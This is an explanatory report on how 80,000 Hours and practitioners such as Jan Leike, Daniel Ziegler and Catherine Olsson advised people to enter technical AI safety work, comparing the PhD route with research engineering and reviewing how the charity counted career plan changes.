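The staff did not think that good marks showed whether someone would enjoy research, which involves years of work on one narrow topic with little feedback. They suggested a series of tests, from shortest to longest. A reader could start by talking to a few PhD students, then take an online course, enter online competitions and work through harder courses and textbooks. The next steps were to read research papers and try to reproduce their results, then do a summer research internship, and finally take a master's degree with research projects. This was one of the most useful parts of the review, because a student who disliked the work could find out in a few weeks, before committing several years to a PhD.

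People in the field disagreed about which test was most revealing. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, had told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people should quickly build the models in recent papers and see whether they enjoyed it. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, by then a research scientist on DeepMind's small safety team, looked for people who became obsessed with puzzles and thought about unanswered questions in their spare time. They also had to be able to explain new ideas clearly to others.

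The difference partly reflects how the two men thought about the job. Research engineers did much of the programming at DeepMind, so programming speed was a better test for a future engineer than for a scientist like Leike. Leike did not require exceptional mathematical talent from everyone either. Theorists needed to be very good at mathematics, but people who ran experiments needed only the fundamentals, such as knowing what an eigenvector is and being able to solve an integral.

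### What students should study

Leike's 2016 syllabus was for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees, and for people moving from other subjects. It centred on machine learning, statistics, deep learning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Leike considered reinforcement learning the most promising approach to general intelligence. He listed a textbook for each subject, usually with the chapters to read, including the first 12 of *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and most of the first eight of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*. He told readers to do plenty of exercises to avoid merely thinking they understood.

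The syllabus also covered older approaches to AI, such as logic and planning; game theory, which deals with several agents acting at once; and philosophy, where the discussion of AI safety had begun. Less central topics were the theory of computation, formal logic, and methods for proving that software meets its specification. Leike then listed 15 universities and four company laboratories where readers could look for internships or PhD places, and advised them not to email everyone on the list.

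His advice on degrees hardly changed between 2016 and 2018. He considered computer science and mathematics the ideal undergraduate subjects, though physics or another quantitative subject would do. He advised students to choose harder courses over easier ones, and mathematics over applied courses, even when the mathematics seemed irrelevant. They should start research early and publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD. He told them to pick a thesis supervisor who had time for them and to work on a topic that interested the supervisor, because students who pursued their own ideas usually got less help. He also recommended going to the main machine learning conferences, after reading the papers of people they hoped to meet.

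He did change his mind about the kind of research worth doing. In 2016 he told undergraduates to write a theoretical thesis. His own doctorate at the Australian National University had been mainly theoretical, and he had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute for six months to do more theory. By March 2018 he thought experiments were more valuable, because few people had tried them in AI safety and progress was easier with them. A student who started a theoretical thesis on his advice in 2016 might have applied for PhDs after he had begun recommending something else. The mathematics was still useful, but detailed advice about such a new field went out of date quickly. The page now carries a notice from April 2024 directing readers to newer courses.

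### Why a doctorate seemed necessary

The simplest reason to take a PhD was that employers asked for one. The staff told readers that they would need a PhD for research positions in universities or companies, but that it was no advantage for industry jobs that were not pure research, and probably not worth the time for those jobs. *AI safety researcher career review*, which 80,000 Hours later posted on the forum, said that research roles at DeepMind and academic centres were likely to require a doctorate, and that these made up a large share of the best jobs.

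Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind wanted skills such as finding good questions, seeing the weaknesses in a paper and presenting results. A PhD was the usual way to learn them, but DeepMind did not care about the certificate itself. Online courses and free software had made the technical material easier to learn, but they did not teach research. He had also noticed that people who tried early on to do AI safety research independently tended not to succeed. He therefore thought some people were in too much of a hurry to start on safety, and that students should learn to do ordinary machine learning research first and turn to safety late in the PhD or after it.

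Starting with a conventional topic had a further benefit that Leike did not mention. In 2015, 80,000 Hours had warned that AI risk research carried some professional risk because the wider academic community did not yet respect it much. A student with several ordinary machine learning papers had less to lose if a safety project went badly.

*Do I need a Ph.D. to work in machine learning?*, part of an online guide for job seekers in the field, gives a less flattering explanation. It argues that companies know people can do machine learning research without a PhD, but ask for one as a sign that an applicant is serious. The people who first read applications often have no technical training, so they rely on such signs. The guide points out that the creators of Keras and PyTorch, two widely used machine learning tools, did not have PhDs.

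The two explanations lead to different advice. If employers wanted the skills, equivalent experience should have been enough, and it sometimes seemed to be. Leike mentioned the Google Brain Residency, a year of research training at the company, and PhD students whom industry laboratories had hired before the students finished their degrees. If employers mainly wanted the credential, an applicant without one needed a way past the initial screening, such as a personal introduction or a well-known piece of work. Few people could count on being an exception in either case, and according to the syllabus, the residency was harder to get into than a top graduate programme.

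The other argument for the degree was that it prepared people for policy work. The staff thought it gave them a technical background and made them more credible to others in policy. Leike agreed that governments needed people who understood the details. Neither the staff nor Leike gave an example of someone whose doctorate had helped them get into policy, and the review said that an economics PhD might suit readers more interested in policy than in programming. Policy is therefore a reasonable second use for the degree, but a weak reason to choose it.

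Leike also had a stake in his advice. His team could not find enough people to hire who had machine learning PhDs and cared about safety, and he ended the interview by asking listeners to apply. He was well placed to know what DeepMind required, but he could not know how many such people the field would employ five or six years later, when his listeners would graduate.

### The costs, and one student's timetable

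Batty named three downsides. The first was that PhDs are hard on people's mental health, because students are often isolated and struggle to adapt to working without much direction. The second was that they take four to six years on relatively low pay. The third was that so many people wanted to enter machine learning that jobs might become hard to get, and there might also be fewer jobs if the technology disappointed. About 700 students had signed up for MIT's introductory course that year, and the professor set extra homework to persuade some of them to leave.

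The demand that made a machine learning PhD valuable was also making it harder to get. Many departments had received a record number of PhD applications. Leike attributed the shortage of places partly to senior academics moving to industry, which left fewer professors to train students.

The table applies the recommended steps and the usual course lengths to a hypothetical American mathematics student with excellent grades and no research experience who read the review at the start of their final undergraduate year.

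| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Talks to PhD students, takes a machine learning course, finds a thesis supervisor |
| Summer 2018 | Graduates and does a research internship |
| September 2018 | Starts a two-year master's degree with a lot of research |
| December 2019 | Applies for PhDs with a finished paper and good references |
| September 2020 | Starts the PhD, with two years of classes |
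| 2022 to 2024 | Does ordinary machine learning research and an internship at a company |
| 2024 | Moves to safety problems |
| Summer 2025 or 2026 | Finishes and takes up a research post |

The whole process takes almost eight or nine years. A student who already had a paper in 2017 could have applied that December and finished in 2023 or 2024. A British student who took a one-year master's degree and then a four-year PhD could have finished in the same years, if the master's left enough time to produce some research.

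This was a long time for a charity that thought the field needed people quickly. The staff advised skipping consulting and applying for a PhD at once, which saved some years, but an American PhD alone takes at least five, as long as the delay they had warned about.

80,000 Hours staff have since answered this objection in *AI safety technical research*. They argue that a PhD is not simply a delay, because people spend the first couple of years of any career learning the basics and can do useful research as students. They also think that fit matters more than speed, and that a student can leave if powerful AI seems to be arriving sooner than expected. This is convincing for a student whose adviser works on safety, but less so for one who followed Leike and spent only the last year or two on safety problems.

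By 2025 the field had also grown roughly tenfold, so the student in the table would have added proportionally about a tenth as much to it as someone who joined in 2017. This weakened the main argument for the career, that so few people were in it.

Batty was right about competition for places. The 2017 advice was to have at least a finished paper, and one or two publications if possible. According to 80,000 Hours, an applicant to a top 20 programme now probably needs a first-author paper at a *workshop* (a smaller meeting attached to a conference) and a third-author paper at a major conference. Many applicants may need a year or two as a research assistant to get that far. 80,000 Hours staff now call their PhD review outdated, as does GabeM in a later guide, *ML Safety Research Advice*, which recommends a PhD only to people who have a good career reason for it, get on with their adviser and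 know what they will work on.

### What the fallback was worth

The advice made a risky plan look reasonable by pointing to the jobs people could get if it failed. The charity had told readers in 2015 that people who left AI safety had good options, especially in technology companies, and Leike said that anyone who did well in a machine learning PhD would easily find a comfortable, well-paid job. The value of this fallback depended on when the plan failed.

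Someone who never got a PhD place lost little except the time spent on applications, since they still had a quantitative degree, some programming skill and perhaps a master's. The review said a master's was enough for most industry jobs outside research, including at companies such as Google.

80,000 Hours and Leike differed on the risk of leaving a PhD early. 80,000 Hours said that people who dropped out lost most of the value of the PhD, which made it riskier than options with earlier benefits. Leike was more optimistic, pointing out that students in the United States could leave with a master's after about two years, and that a top laboratory might hire them before they finished. Both could be right, because the outcome depended on why a student left. A student who left for a job at a laboratory was in an excellent position, but one who left because of isolation or a failed project might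 have few results to show an employer. In Europe, where students often have a master's before they begin, leaving early brings no new qualification.

A person who finished the PhD but could not find a safety job, or no longer wanted one, had the most choices. They could work on policy, apply machine learning to health, join a start-up or go into finance. Someone in the industry told the staff that the degree was good preparation for quantitative hedge funds, which trade using mathematical models. This back-up became more respectable in September 2018, when 80,000 Hours' *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018) listed earning to give in quantitative trading among ten priority paths, along with AI safety research. The staff warned that all ten were "extremely competitive" but thought them worth testing for anyone with a chance of being a good fit.

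This evidence supports the claim that a machine learning PhD was unlikely to leave someone unemployed. It does not show that the degree was worth doing for the fallback jobs, because many of them were open to people without a PhD. The review's salary table included engineers with only a first degree. Someone earning the table's lowest salary, $117,000, for the five or six years of an American PhD would have made about $585,000 to $700,000 before tax, while a student would have earned a fraction of that. Higher pay after the degree might make up some of the difference, but the staff did not estimate how much.

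The difficulty is greater for a reader who planned to donate the salary. In the interview where he reassured people about jobs, Leike said that technical AI safety was so much shorter of people than of money that he would not worry about raising more money. Someone who failed at safety research and took a hedge fund job could therefore do much less for the problem that had led them to take the degree, though their donations might still help with others.

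The fallback also depended on continued enthusiasm for AI. If companies had lost interest in machine learning, their safety jobs and well-paid jobs outside safety would probably have disappeared together. According to the review, salaries could fall but would probably stay high for a decade. Demand has held up so far, and people who took this risk in 2017 have not suffered for it.

People skilled enough to get into a good programme were best placed to use the fallback, and some did not need to finish it. Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and got the job. 80,000 Hours noted when it interviewed him that the PhD might have taken six years.

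## The advice to skip the PhD and become an engineer

On 2 November 2018, 80,000 Hours described a much faster way into AI safety than the one in its PhD review. In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, who had both left doctorates to become engineers at OpenAI. Olsson, who had since moved to Google Brain, also wrote a step-by-step guide for listeners who wanted to follow them, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). Both guests expected that others could make the same move.

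The charity did not withdraw its advice on doctorates. Wiblin said on the podcast that the route through a PhD was already clear and that people knew much less about how to get a useful safety job without one.

### How Ziegler and Olsson got their jobs

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he did research on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software works. He helped to prove that a file system would never lose a user's data. He had hardly any experience of machine learning, but he wanted to work on AI safety, so he applied for machine learning PhDs. Stanford accepted him, but he took leave after two weeks. He felt he would need a lot of time to catch up, and a medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, added to the stress. He also had no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference.

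Ziegler took a couple of months off, helped with a project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and decided he would rather build things. In early 2018 he talked to Dario Amodei, who led the safety team at OpenAI. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, which another member of the team had compiled, and told him to read them and write working versions of some of the programs in them. Ziegler did this with a housemate for six weeks, sometimes for 12 hours a day. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs, and he started at OpenAI in May as the safety team's first research engineer.

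After earning a degree from MIT in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences, Olsson spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. She liked her laboratory and her project, but she was unhappy and for a long time did not know why. She later attributed this to solitary work, slow feedback and the lack of a specific goal. In the spring of 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and asked if he had any jobs. OpenAI was hiring software engineers and gave her a trial project, which she did in the afternoons and evenings. She left with a master's degree and moved to San Francisco before she had a firm offer.

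At OpenAI she worked on software that let AI programs practise on computer games. By 2018 she was on a Google Brain team studying *adversarial examples*, images altered so slightly that a person would still label them the same way, but a machine learning system gives them a completely different label.

### What engineers could do for safety

Olsson saw AI safety as a community of people who used the same phrase for very different kinds of work, rather than as one field. On some of their questions, researchers agreed on the tools and on what counted as progress. She called this a paradigm, a term she took from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Adversarial examples had a paradigm, so an engineer who could read the papers and use the standard software could start work on new attacks and defences straight away. Other questions had no paradigm yet, and hiring more programmers would not help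 answer them.

OpenAI's safety team had much work of the first kind. For many reinforcement learning tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward that captures what people want. In 2017 the team had shown people pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot moving and asked which was better. A system learned from their answers what they wanted, and after a few hundred comparisons the robot could do a backflip. The team now wanted to apply the same method to language, and it needed faster training, better tools for managing experiments, and websites to collect human judgements. It was advertising for a software engineer and did not require any knowledge of machine learning.

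Ziegler's job was to turn the researchers' ideas into prototypes and find out which parts mattered. He estimated that perhaps 75 per cent of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: writing code, running experiments, adjusting settings and fixing bugs. Because he took over some of this work, two research scientists on the team, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, had more time to think about the overall design. He believed that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least six months. This claim about the counterfactual was more specific than 80,000 Hours could usually get, though Ziegler was judging his own value.

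### The guide, step by step

Olsson wrote for strong software engineers who were interested in AI safety. They needed a bachelor's degree in a technical subject, or comparable experience, and usually had to be willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Her benchmark for engineering skill was whether they could pass a software engineering interview at Google. People who met these conditions could apply immediately for jobs that did not involve machine learning, and she thought a few months of study might be enough to prepare them for machine learning jobs.

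| Stage | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| See whether the work appeals | Read two blog posts about the difficulties of machine learning | No figure |
| Learn the basics | Take an online course, either fast.ai's or Google's | A few hours a week |
| Learn to implement and debug algorithms | Read a few dozen papers in one subfield and rewrite a few of its main algorithms | At least 200 hours |
| Apply | Start with safety teams, then try related jobs and one-year residencies | No figure |

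Engineers could do the second stage while keeping their jobs. Large technology companies ran internal courses, and Olsson suggested that engineers elsewhere ask their manager for a fifth of their time to learn machine learning and see if it could improve one of the company's products.

In the third and most important stage, readers were to choose a subfield that mattered to a laboratory they wanted to join. Olsson suggested four: deep reinforcement learning, defences against adversarial examples, proofs about how neural networks behave, and interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a network. Readers did not need to do original research or study safety. She thought famous, well-understood algorithms were better for learning. She also told readers to email the team for comments on their plan before they began. On the podcast she said outsiders often set themselves enormous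 reading lists, and someone in the job would probably tell them to drop half or more.

The guide used Ziegler as its worked example. He and his housemate read 20 to 30 of the papers on the list, taking about an hour and a half to read each one and half an hour to discuss it. They spent most of their time coding algorithms from two families of reinforcement learning. In *Q-learning*, the program estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring and chooses the best. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the program's behaviour directly to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Each algorithm took them between two and ten days. They tested it first on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then on a harder one, such as the Atari game Breakout.

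They stopped work on some algorithms when the program more or less ran. With one, called PPO, they carried on until it came close to the performance of OpenAI's published version, and learned how frustrating the work could be. One bug took a week. The program kept settling on the same few actions, despite a bonus meant to make it try others. They turned the bonus up as far as it would go and nothing changed, so they realized it was not connected to the learning process. The fault was in a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Even after they fixed it, their scores were too low until they noticed small differences in how OpenAI's version prepared the images from the game, which mattered more than some of their real bugs.

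The mathematics required was modest compared with that in the textbooks on Leike's syllabus. Ziegler used basic probability, linear algebra and enough calculus to understand gradients, which show how a small change in each of a network's settings would affect its errors. Olsson said that knowing what a gradient meant was more important than being able to calculate one, since the software did that. Ziegler later wished he had spent a little more time on the fundamentals.

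The figure of 200 hours was optimistic for most readers. Ziegler's six weeks would come to 240 hours even at 40 hours a week, and he worked much longer days for part of that time. He was also a very strong computer scientist and had a partner to work with. Someone studying eight hours a week after work would need about six months to reach 200 hours. Olsson did call the figure a minimum and said that people with less experience would probably need more.

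Olsson and Ziegler gave different advice on how to judge readiness. Ziegler suggested spending a couple of days trying to reproduce a paper, because people would soon notice if they found it unbearable. Olsson said that a few weekends would not give a good signal, and recalled an engineer at OpenAI who had needed a month to get one algorithm right. Both can be correct, because a few days may show that someone hates the work, but a person who fails to finish in that time has learned very little about their ability.

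### Where to apply

OpenAI's safety team, MIRI and Ought all had openings for engineers with no machine learning experience. Ought, a small non-profit that studied how to break hard questions into easier ones, wanted people interested in programming language design. For those who had completed the third stage, the guide listed two teams at DeepMind, several groups at Google, OpenAI's safety team, and one- or two-year posts at CHAI. Olsson told applicants to say which area they wanted to work in, after checking that the company had someone working on it.

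The guide advised people who could not get a safety job to look for one that taught relevant skills and move into safety later. It acknowledged that this fallback had a weakness, since ordinary research engineering jobs at the big laboratories were likely to be more competitive than those on the safety teams.

Around the same time Ozzie Gooen, a programmer in the effective altruism movement, posted *Current AI Safety Roles for Software Engineers* (2018), a list of openings, on a forum for AI safety researchers. Olsson commented with some corrections, saying that OpenAI had just hired Chris Olah, so interpretability would be a growing part of its work, and that DeepMind had a second group doing relevant research besides the one known for safety. She also said she kept meeting fairly junior researchers who cared about the long-term risks and worked on relevant problems without belonging to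 a safety team. She concluded that anyone who could get a job anywhere in Google Brain, DeepMind or another industrial research laboratory could probably find a suitable mentor and start doing useful work.

Her view on the podcast was less generous. When Wiblin asked whether it helped to work on capabilities at an important laboratory while caring about safety, she replied that caring about something was "not an impact plan". People had to know what they would do there, such as gain a particular skill or reach a position where they could affect decisions. The two statements are consistent if the more generous comment was about people who would actively look for safety work at the laboratory. It does not support taking any laboratory job and hoping it leads to safety work. She also knew only the people who had managed the move, since those who had meant to work on safety and drifted away would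 not have been talking to her about it.

### What two successes can show

Ziegler and Olsson showed that OpenAI would hire people without doctorates to do serious technical work. The job advertisements in the guide support the same conclusion without relying on anyone's memory or luck.

The two cases cannot show how likely anyone else was to succeed. 80,000 Hours could have recorded the same interview whether one in ten or one in a hundred of the people who tried Ziegler's method had got a job, though Ziegler did not think many people had tried it. Wiblin said that one ought to look at everyone who had taken a strategy, including those for whom it had gone badly, and asked for stories of failure. Ziegler remembered a couple of people, clever and good at software, who had done trials with OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too painful. One of them now worked at MIRI. They had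 reached the trial stage and then chosen to leave, so we learn nothing from them about applicants who never got a reply, and the charity interviewed none of those.

The two engineers also had unusual advantages. Both had computer science degrees from MIT and had won places on PhD programmes, so they had already passed the selection for the slower route. Each had a contact at OpenAI and applied when it was expanding. Ziegler could afford to live without a salary for several months. Both were open about this. Olsson said that OpenAI might not have been hiring if she had left her PhD in a different year, and that people who struggled should not assume they lacked ability. Ziegler said that his knowledge had been shaky after six weeks, that he had got through interviews without properly understanding some of the basics, and that most people should expect to take longer.

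Wiblin asked what fraction of software developers could make a similar move, and Olsson said "most", while admitting that she was going out on a limb. She said machine learning was frustrating but "not that hard", and she was in a good position to judge how hard the work was. She had much less evidence about whether laboratories would hire most developers, even if they could learn the job.

The best argument for the engineering route held even if the success rate was low. Six weeks of study is about 2 per cent of a six-year doctorate. Someone who studied for a few months and got no offers had still learned skills that other employers wanted, and had found out early whether they could stand the work. Someone whose doctorate failed in its third year had lost far more. The argument applied only to people with savings or a sympathetic manager. For people who had neither, Wiblin pointed to Effective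 Altruism Grants, which might cover their living costs while they retrained but was not open to applications at the time.

### The two routes compared

The contrast between six weeks and six years was partly misleading. Ziegler had been programming for much of his life before his six weeks began. A mathematics graduate who had written only short scripts would have needed a year or more of practice to pass a Google interview, and the guide did not cover that stage. Ziegler hoped that he would have done useful safety research during a PhD, so not all six years would have been preparation. The PhD would also have qualified him for a different job.

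| | PhD | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Quantitative degree and some research | Technical degree and strong programming |
| Time to a safety job | Roughly six to nine years | A few months, once the programming is good enough |
| Main skill learned | Choosing and carrying out research | Turning ideas into working experiments |
| Usual job | Research scientist | Research engineer |
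| Frequent reason for leaving | Isolation and lack of direction | Dislike of debugging |

The main disagreement was about what the field lacked. People who recommended the PhD believed it needed more researchers who could decide which questions to ask. The engineering route made sense if there were already more good ideas than people to test them, and Ziegler openly relied on that assumption. He had compared the approaches of different groups, judged OpenAI's the most promising and joined a team that already had a plan, so he did not have to invent one himself, as he had worried about doing at Stanford. An engineer's contribution therefore depended heavily on choosing the right team, and the less a newcomer knew about safety, the harder it was to choose well.

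Neither Olsson nor Ziegler saw a rigid boundary between engineers and scientists. Olsson divided the work into four skills: ordinary software engineering, machine learning implementation, choosing research directions, and theory. Engineers mostly used the first two and scientists leaned towards the last two, but titles were only a rough guide. Olsson had spent part of the previous year on a project she had thought of herself, and Ziegler wanted to move towards setting his own agenda. He did so fairly soon, as first author of a 2019 paper on training language models with human preferences. Judging by Leike's account of DeepMind's engineers, the division was sharper there.

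The two engineers agreed with more of the older advice about who should take a PhD than the episode's title implied. Olsson recommended a PhD to people who needed several years with a mentor with excellent judgement, and a one-year residency to those who needed less mentoring. Ziegler thought a PhD suited people who had their own questions and believed a university was the right place to pursue them. Like Leike, both thought a student might do better to learn research on another subject before turning to safety, as Christiano had done with a PhD in theoretical computer science.

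Engineering suited people who liked working in teams, wanted quick results and could tolerate programs that failed for no visible reason. Olsson also advised most students not to go straight from the set tasks of an undergraduate degree to the unstructured work of a PhD. Engineering could also come before a PhD. She said that a year as a software engineer at OpenAI would have been a very good start to a doctorate, and Ziegler felt far better prepared for one than when he had arrived at Stanford. Trying engineering first was therefore safer for an undecided programmer, but less suitable for a mathematician who already had a paper and good references, which would lose value with time.

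### Engineers after GPT-3

The case for becoming an engineer grew much stronger over the next three years. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do a surprising range of tasks. Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, an AI company focused on safety, argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that GPT-3 had changed safety research, because people could now run experiments on systems that might share some of the faults of more dangerous ones. These experiments needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and he said a shortage of great engineers was holding back Anthropic's safety work.

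Jones went further than Olsson on who did research. He wrote that Anthropic had no firm distinction between engineers and researchers, and that the boundary was dissolving at every industrial laboratory he knew. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. At Anthropic, some people inclined toward engineering spent weeks studying how models learned, while one of the purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communication protocol. He thought many engineers applied for research jobs because they imagined engineers only tidied up other people's prototypes, and then did badly because employers judged them on the wrong skills.

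Jones's test was whether an applicant could, with a few weeks' work, add a new feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. He told people who could to apply immediately. The post was partly a recruitment notice, and it offered little to anyone below that standard. Jones had planned a companion piece on how to reach it, but found the subject much harder than he had expected. A reader with more than five years' experience as an average software engineer asked how to become the kind Jones wanted, since the charity's software engineering guide seemed to be for beginners. Another reader, a self-taught web developer, had spent four frustrating years trying to get into machine learning or AI safety. People like them had been largely absent from the podcast. These two readers, like Ziegler and Olsson, are not a representative sample, but they show that the route could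 be slow for people who were already programmers.

Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) argued that the field also needed designers, product managers and web developers. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than when she wrote it, and that applicants needed to know less about AI safety than the guide implied.

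Not everyone accepted that engineers were the scarcer group. Adam Gleave, who now runs the research non-profit FAR AI, used the same four skills as Olsson in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*. He wrote that a good software engineer could usually learn machine learning implementation, but that research direction and theory took a long time to learn and required experienced colleagues. Most of the industrial groups he had talked to slightly preferred to hire researchers, though they would rather have a great engineer than an average researcher. He was writing in 2020, so he and Jones may both have been right when they wrote, and they were also describing different employers.

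*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) tried to settle the matter by replacing the two job titles with two functions. *Research leads* choose and run projects, and *research contributors* carry them out quickly and well. Rogers-Smith took the distinction from Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, which still required a doctorate for its research scientists but not for its research engineers. Other organisations had no such rule, but most of the people who led research there had PhDs. Shah, like Leike, explained this by saying that a PhD was the usual way to learn research skills. He could also name ten people without PhDs who were clearly worth funding as leads, but thought that several of them might still do much better work in five years if they got one.

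Rogers-Smith collected employers' own tests for contributors. DeepMind was interested in anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, close to Olsson's 2018 figure. A staff member at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, said that people who could write a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models, should already be talking to Redwood. Rogers-Smith pointed out that Jones's test identified people whom Anthropic would hire at once and expect to contribute in their first week, and did not measure whether someone could reach that level. He also suggested papers to reproduce, including one of the harder ones, Ziegler's from 2019.

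Unlike Olsson, he worried that people who spent a couple of years building skills in a job unrelated to safety might never move into safety work, because it is easy to convince yourself that your present work is helping. He thought this could happen even at laboratories that claimed to focus on safety.

### What 80,000 Hours advises now

The charity's current career review of technical safety research first appeared in 2023 and relies heavily on Rogers-Smith. The August 2026 version said that strong software engineers could apply for contributor jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning. It also said that someone who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD programme was on course to become a research lead. 80,000 Hours describes the PhD as "practically the default" for leads, although contributors can also work their way up, and the two roles are increasingly hard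 to tell apart at some large laboratories. The staff think that leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit matters more than the type of job.

They say contributors often have better ways to prepare than a doctorate. They recommend a software job at a large technology company or a promising start-up, followed if possible by a machine learning job at a leading AI company, though they warn that such companies may do harm. This partly reverses the charity's December 2017 advice against starting out in software engineering or a start-up. The advice changed because programming has become a central skill in safety research, so the experience now counts as preparation for the field itself.

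The review is more cautious than the 2018 podcast about how long this takes. The staff have seen exceptionally talented people move from other quantitative subjects in less than a year, but say others may need several years. They also warn that many people find it difficult to study alone, without structure or a mentor. Ziegler had a housemate and advice from the head of the team, so the warning is a fair correction to his example.

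Parts of the page are old, including the median pay of a Bay Area software engineer in 2020, a 2022 estimate that about 300 people worked on technical safety, and the hiring tests from Anthropic and DeepMind that Rogers-Smith quoted. The page does not cover whether AI systems that can write code have changed the choice between a doctorate and engineering. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, still advises experienced software engineers to reproduce a paper and change one variable, because research code is messy and getting it to work draws on their skills. One of its suggested projects starts from research by the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can do keeps doubling.

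If that growth continues, the 2018 advice becomes less convincing. In six weeks, Ziegler learned to turn the mathematics in a paper into a working program, and employers will pay less for that skill if software can do much of the work. Engineers would still have to notice when a result was wrong, and the ability to choose good experiments, which a PhD is meant to teach, would become relatively more valuable. But the length of a PhD is also a bigger concern than it once seemed. In 2022, Rogers-Smith noted that people who expected human-level AI within five years saw little point in a PhD, because students would probably do no useful work before it arrived, while those who expected it in 15 years worried less about the delay.

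He advised undecided people to do some research first, then apply for both PhDs and engineering jobs and compare the offers. Research experience helps with either application, provided it is not too theoretical and the applicant eventually does enough engineering. Engineering practice helps less with a PhD application.

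## How many people followed the advice

By December 2017, 80,000 Hours knew of more than 15 people who were at graduate school and aiming for technical AI safety research because of its advice. One had published a paper on AI safety and another three were working on one. The count of 15 is the clearest published figure for the PhD route, and it comes from the organisation that gave the advice. 80,000 Hours collected such numbers to decide where to focus and to show donors what their money had achieved.

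### How the staff counted

80,000 Hours changed its definition of a plan change over the years. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* reported 107 plan changes by December 2013, counting any 20 per cent shift in a person's plans for which 80,000 Hours could plausibly take credit. Its *New definition of a significant plan change* dropped this rule because a 20 per cent shift was hard to measure. Taken literally, the rule also covered someone who went from 80 per cent sure of a career to completely sure of it, although the staff had never counted such people. From then on, the staff relied on people's own reports that they had switched to a better plan.

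80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* gives 453 plan changes by that definition at the end of 2015. The 2017 review gives 341 for the three years to November 2015, including 21 in 2013. Figures from different reviews therefore cannot be combined into a single series.

Most reports came through surveys on the website, in the newsletter and at workshops, or from people the staff had advised. Each week the staff checked and rated the new reports, often after contacting the person for more detail. For each of the largest changes, they wrote a case study and asked outsiders to estimate the value of the change. If someone had started work on AI safety, for instance, the staff asked a couple of researchers in the field to guess how successful that person might be.

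The staff introduced the ratings in October 2015 to make it harder to hit growth targets by collecting many small changes (80,000 Hours, 2016). They added the ratings together, so two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 made 21 points. The total depended heavily on the scale. When the staff added categories of 100 and 1000, the 2017 total rose from 1,205 points to about 2,400 for the same career changes. One person rated 1000 accounted for about 40 per cent of the new total.

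In an appendix to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) described what typically earned each rating. The table gives the examples closest to AI safety.

| Rating | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 100 | Becomes an AI strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI |
| 10 | Starts graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety |
| 1 | Changes degree subject, or has about a 10 per cent chance of making a rated-10 change |

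A student who had just begun a machine learning PhD could therefore count as a large success. The staff often gave a 10 to someone with roughly a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in an option rated 100, though they thought the chance was a bit higher in practice. If those odds applied to the 15 graduate students, one or two would reach a position like the one in the top row. Others might still do useful work at a lower level.

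### Large changes in all careers

The next table comes from the 80,000 Hours review of 2018 and covers every career the organisation recommended. Each year ends in November.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New changes rated 10 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 38 |
| New changes rated 100 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Earlier rated-10 changes downgraded | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

One change was also rated 1000, in 2017. Adding the rows does not give the number of people, because someone rated 10 in one year and 100 in a later year appears in both. The 2017 review first listed 11 changes rated 10 for 2015 and 19 for 2016, then gave the lower figures in the table after staff had moved the best cases into the new category.

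The jump in 2017 was partly real. After switching from workshops to individual calls, the staff were recording about seven large changes a month by the autumn, compared with fewer than two in 2016. But they also recorded 11 and 13 in two months when they made a special effort to find out what had happened to people. On average, people's large changes were reported two years after their first visit to the website, so much of the growth in 2017 reflects what people read in 2015, when the first career review on AI risk came out.

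The staff gave several explanations for the fall in 2018. They had applied a stricter standard, which they thought might have lowered the count by 20 per cent, and they had lost a team member for more than six months. They also worried that the calls might have become less effective. In the appendix, they added that they had raised their bar for recommending technical AI research, and that fewer people had moved into it as a result.

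Few of the early large career changes involved AI. Among the 32 people with a rating of 10 from 2015 and 2016, the 2016 review lists two who had switched to AI safety research, one to machine learning at graduate school, and one to building up the AI safety field. Half of the 32 had taken jobs at effective altruist organisations.

In 2017, the staff focused most on technical AI safety but did not publish how many large changes were in that area. They described five of the 50 new large changes as being in AI policy and strategy, nine as jobs at effective altruist organisations, and four as moves into earning to give. That leaves at most 32 for technical safety, support jobs at AI organisations and work on biological risks combined.

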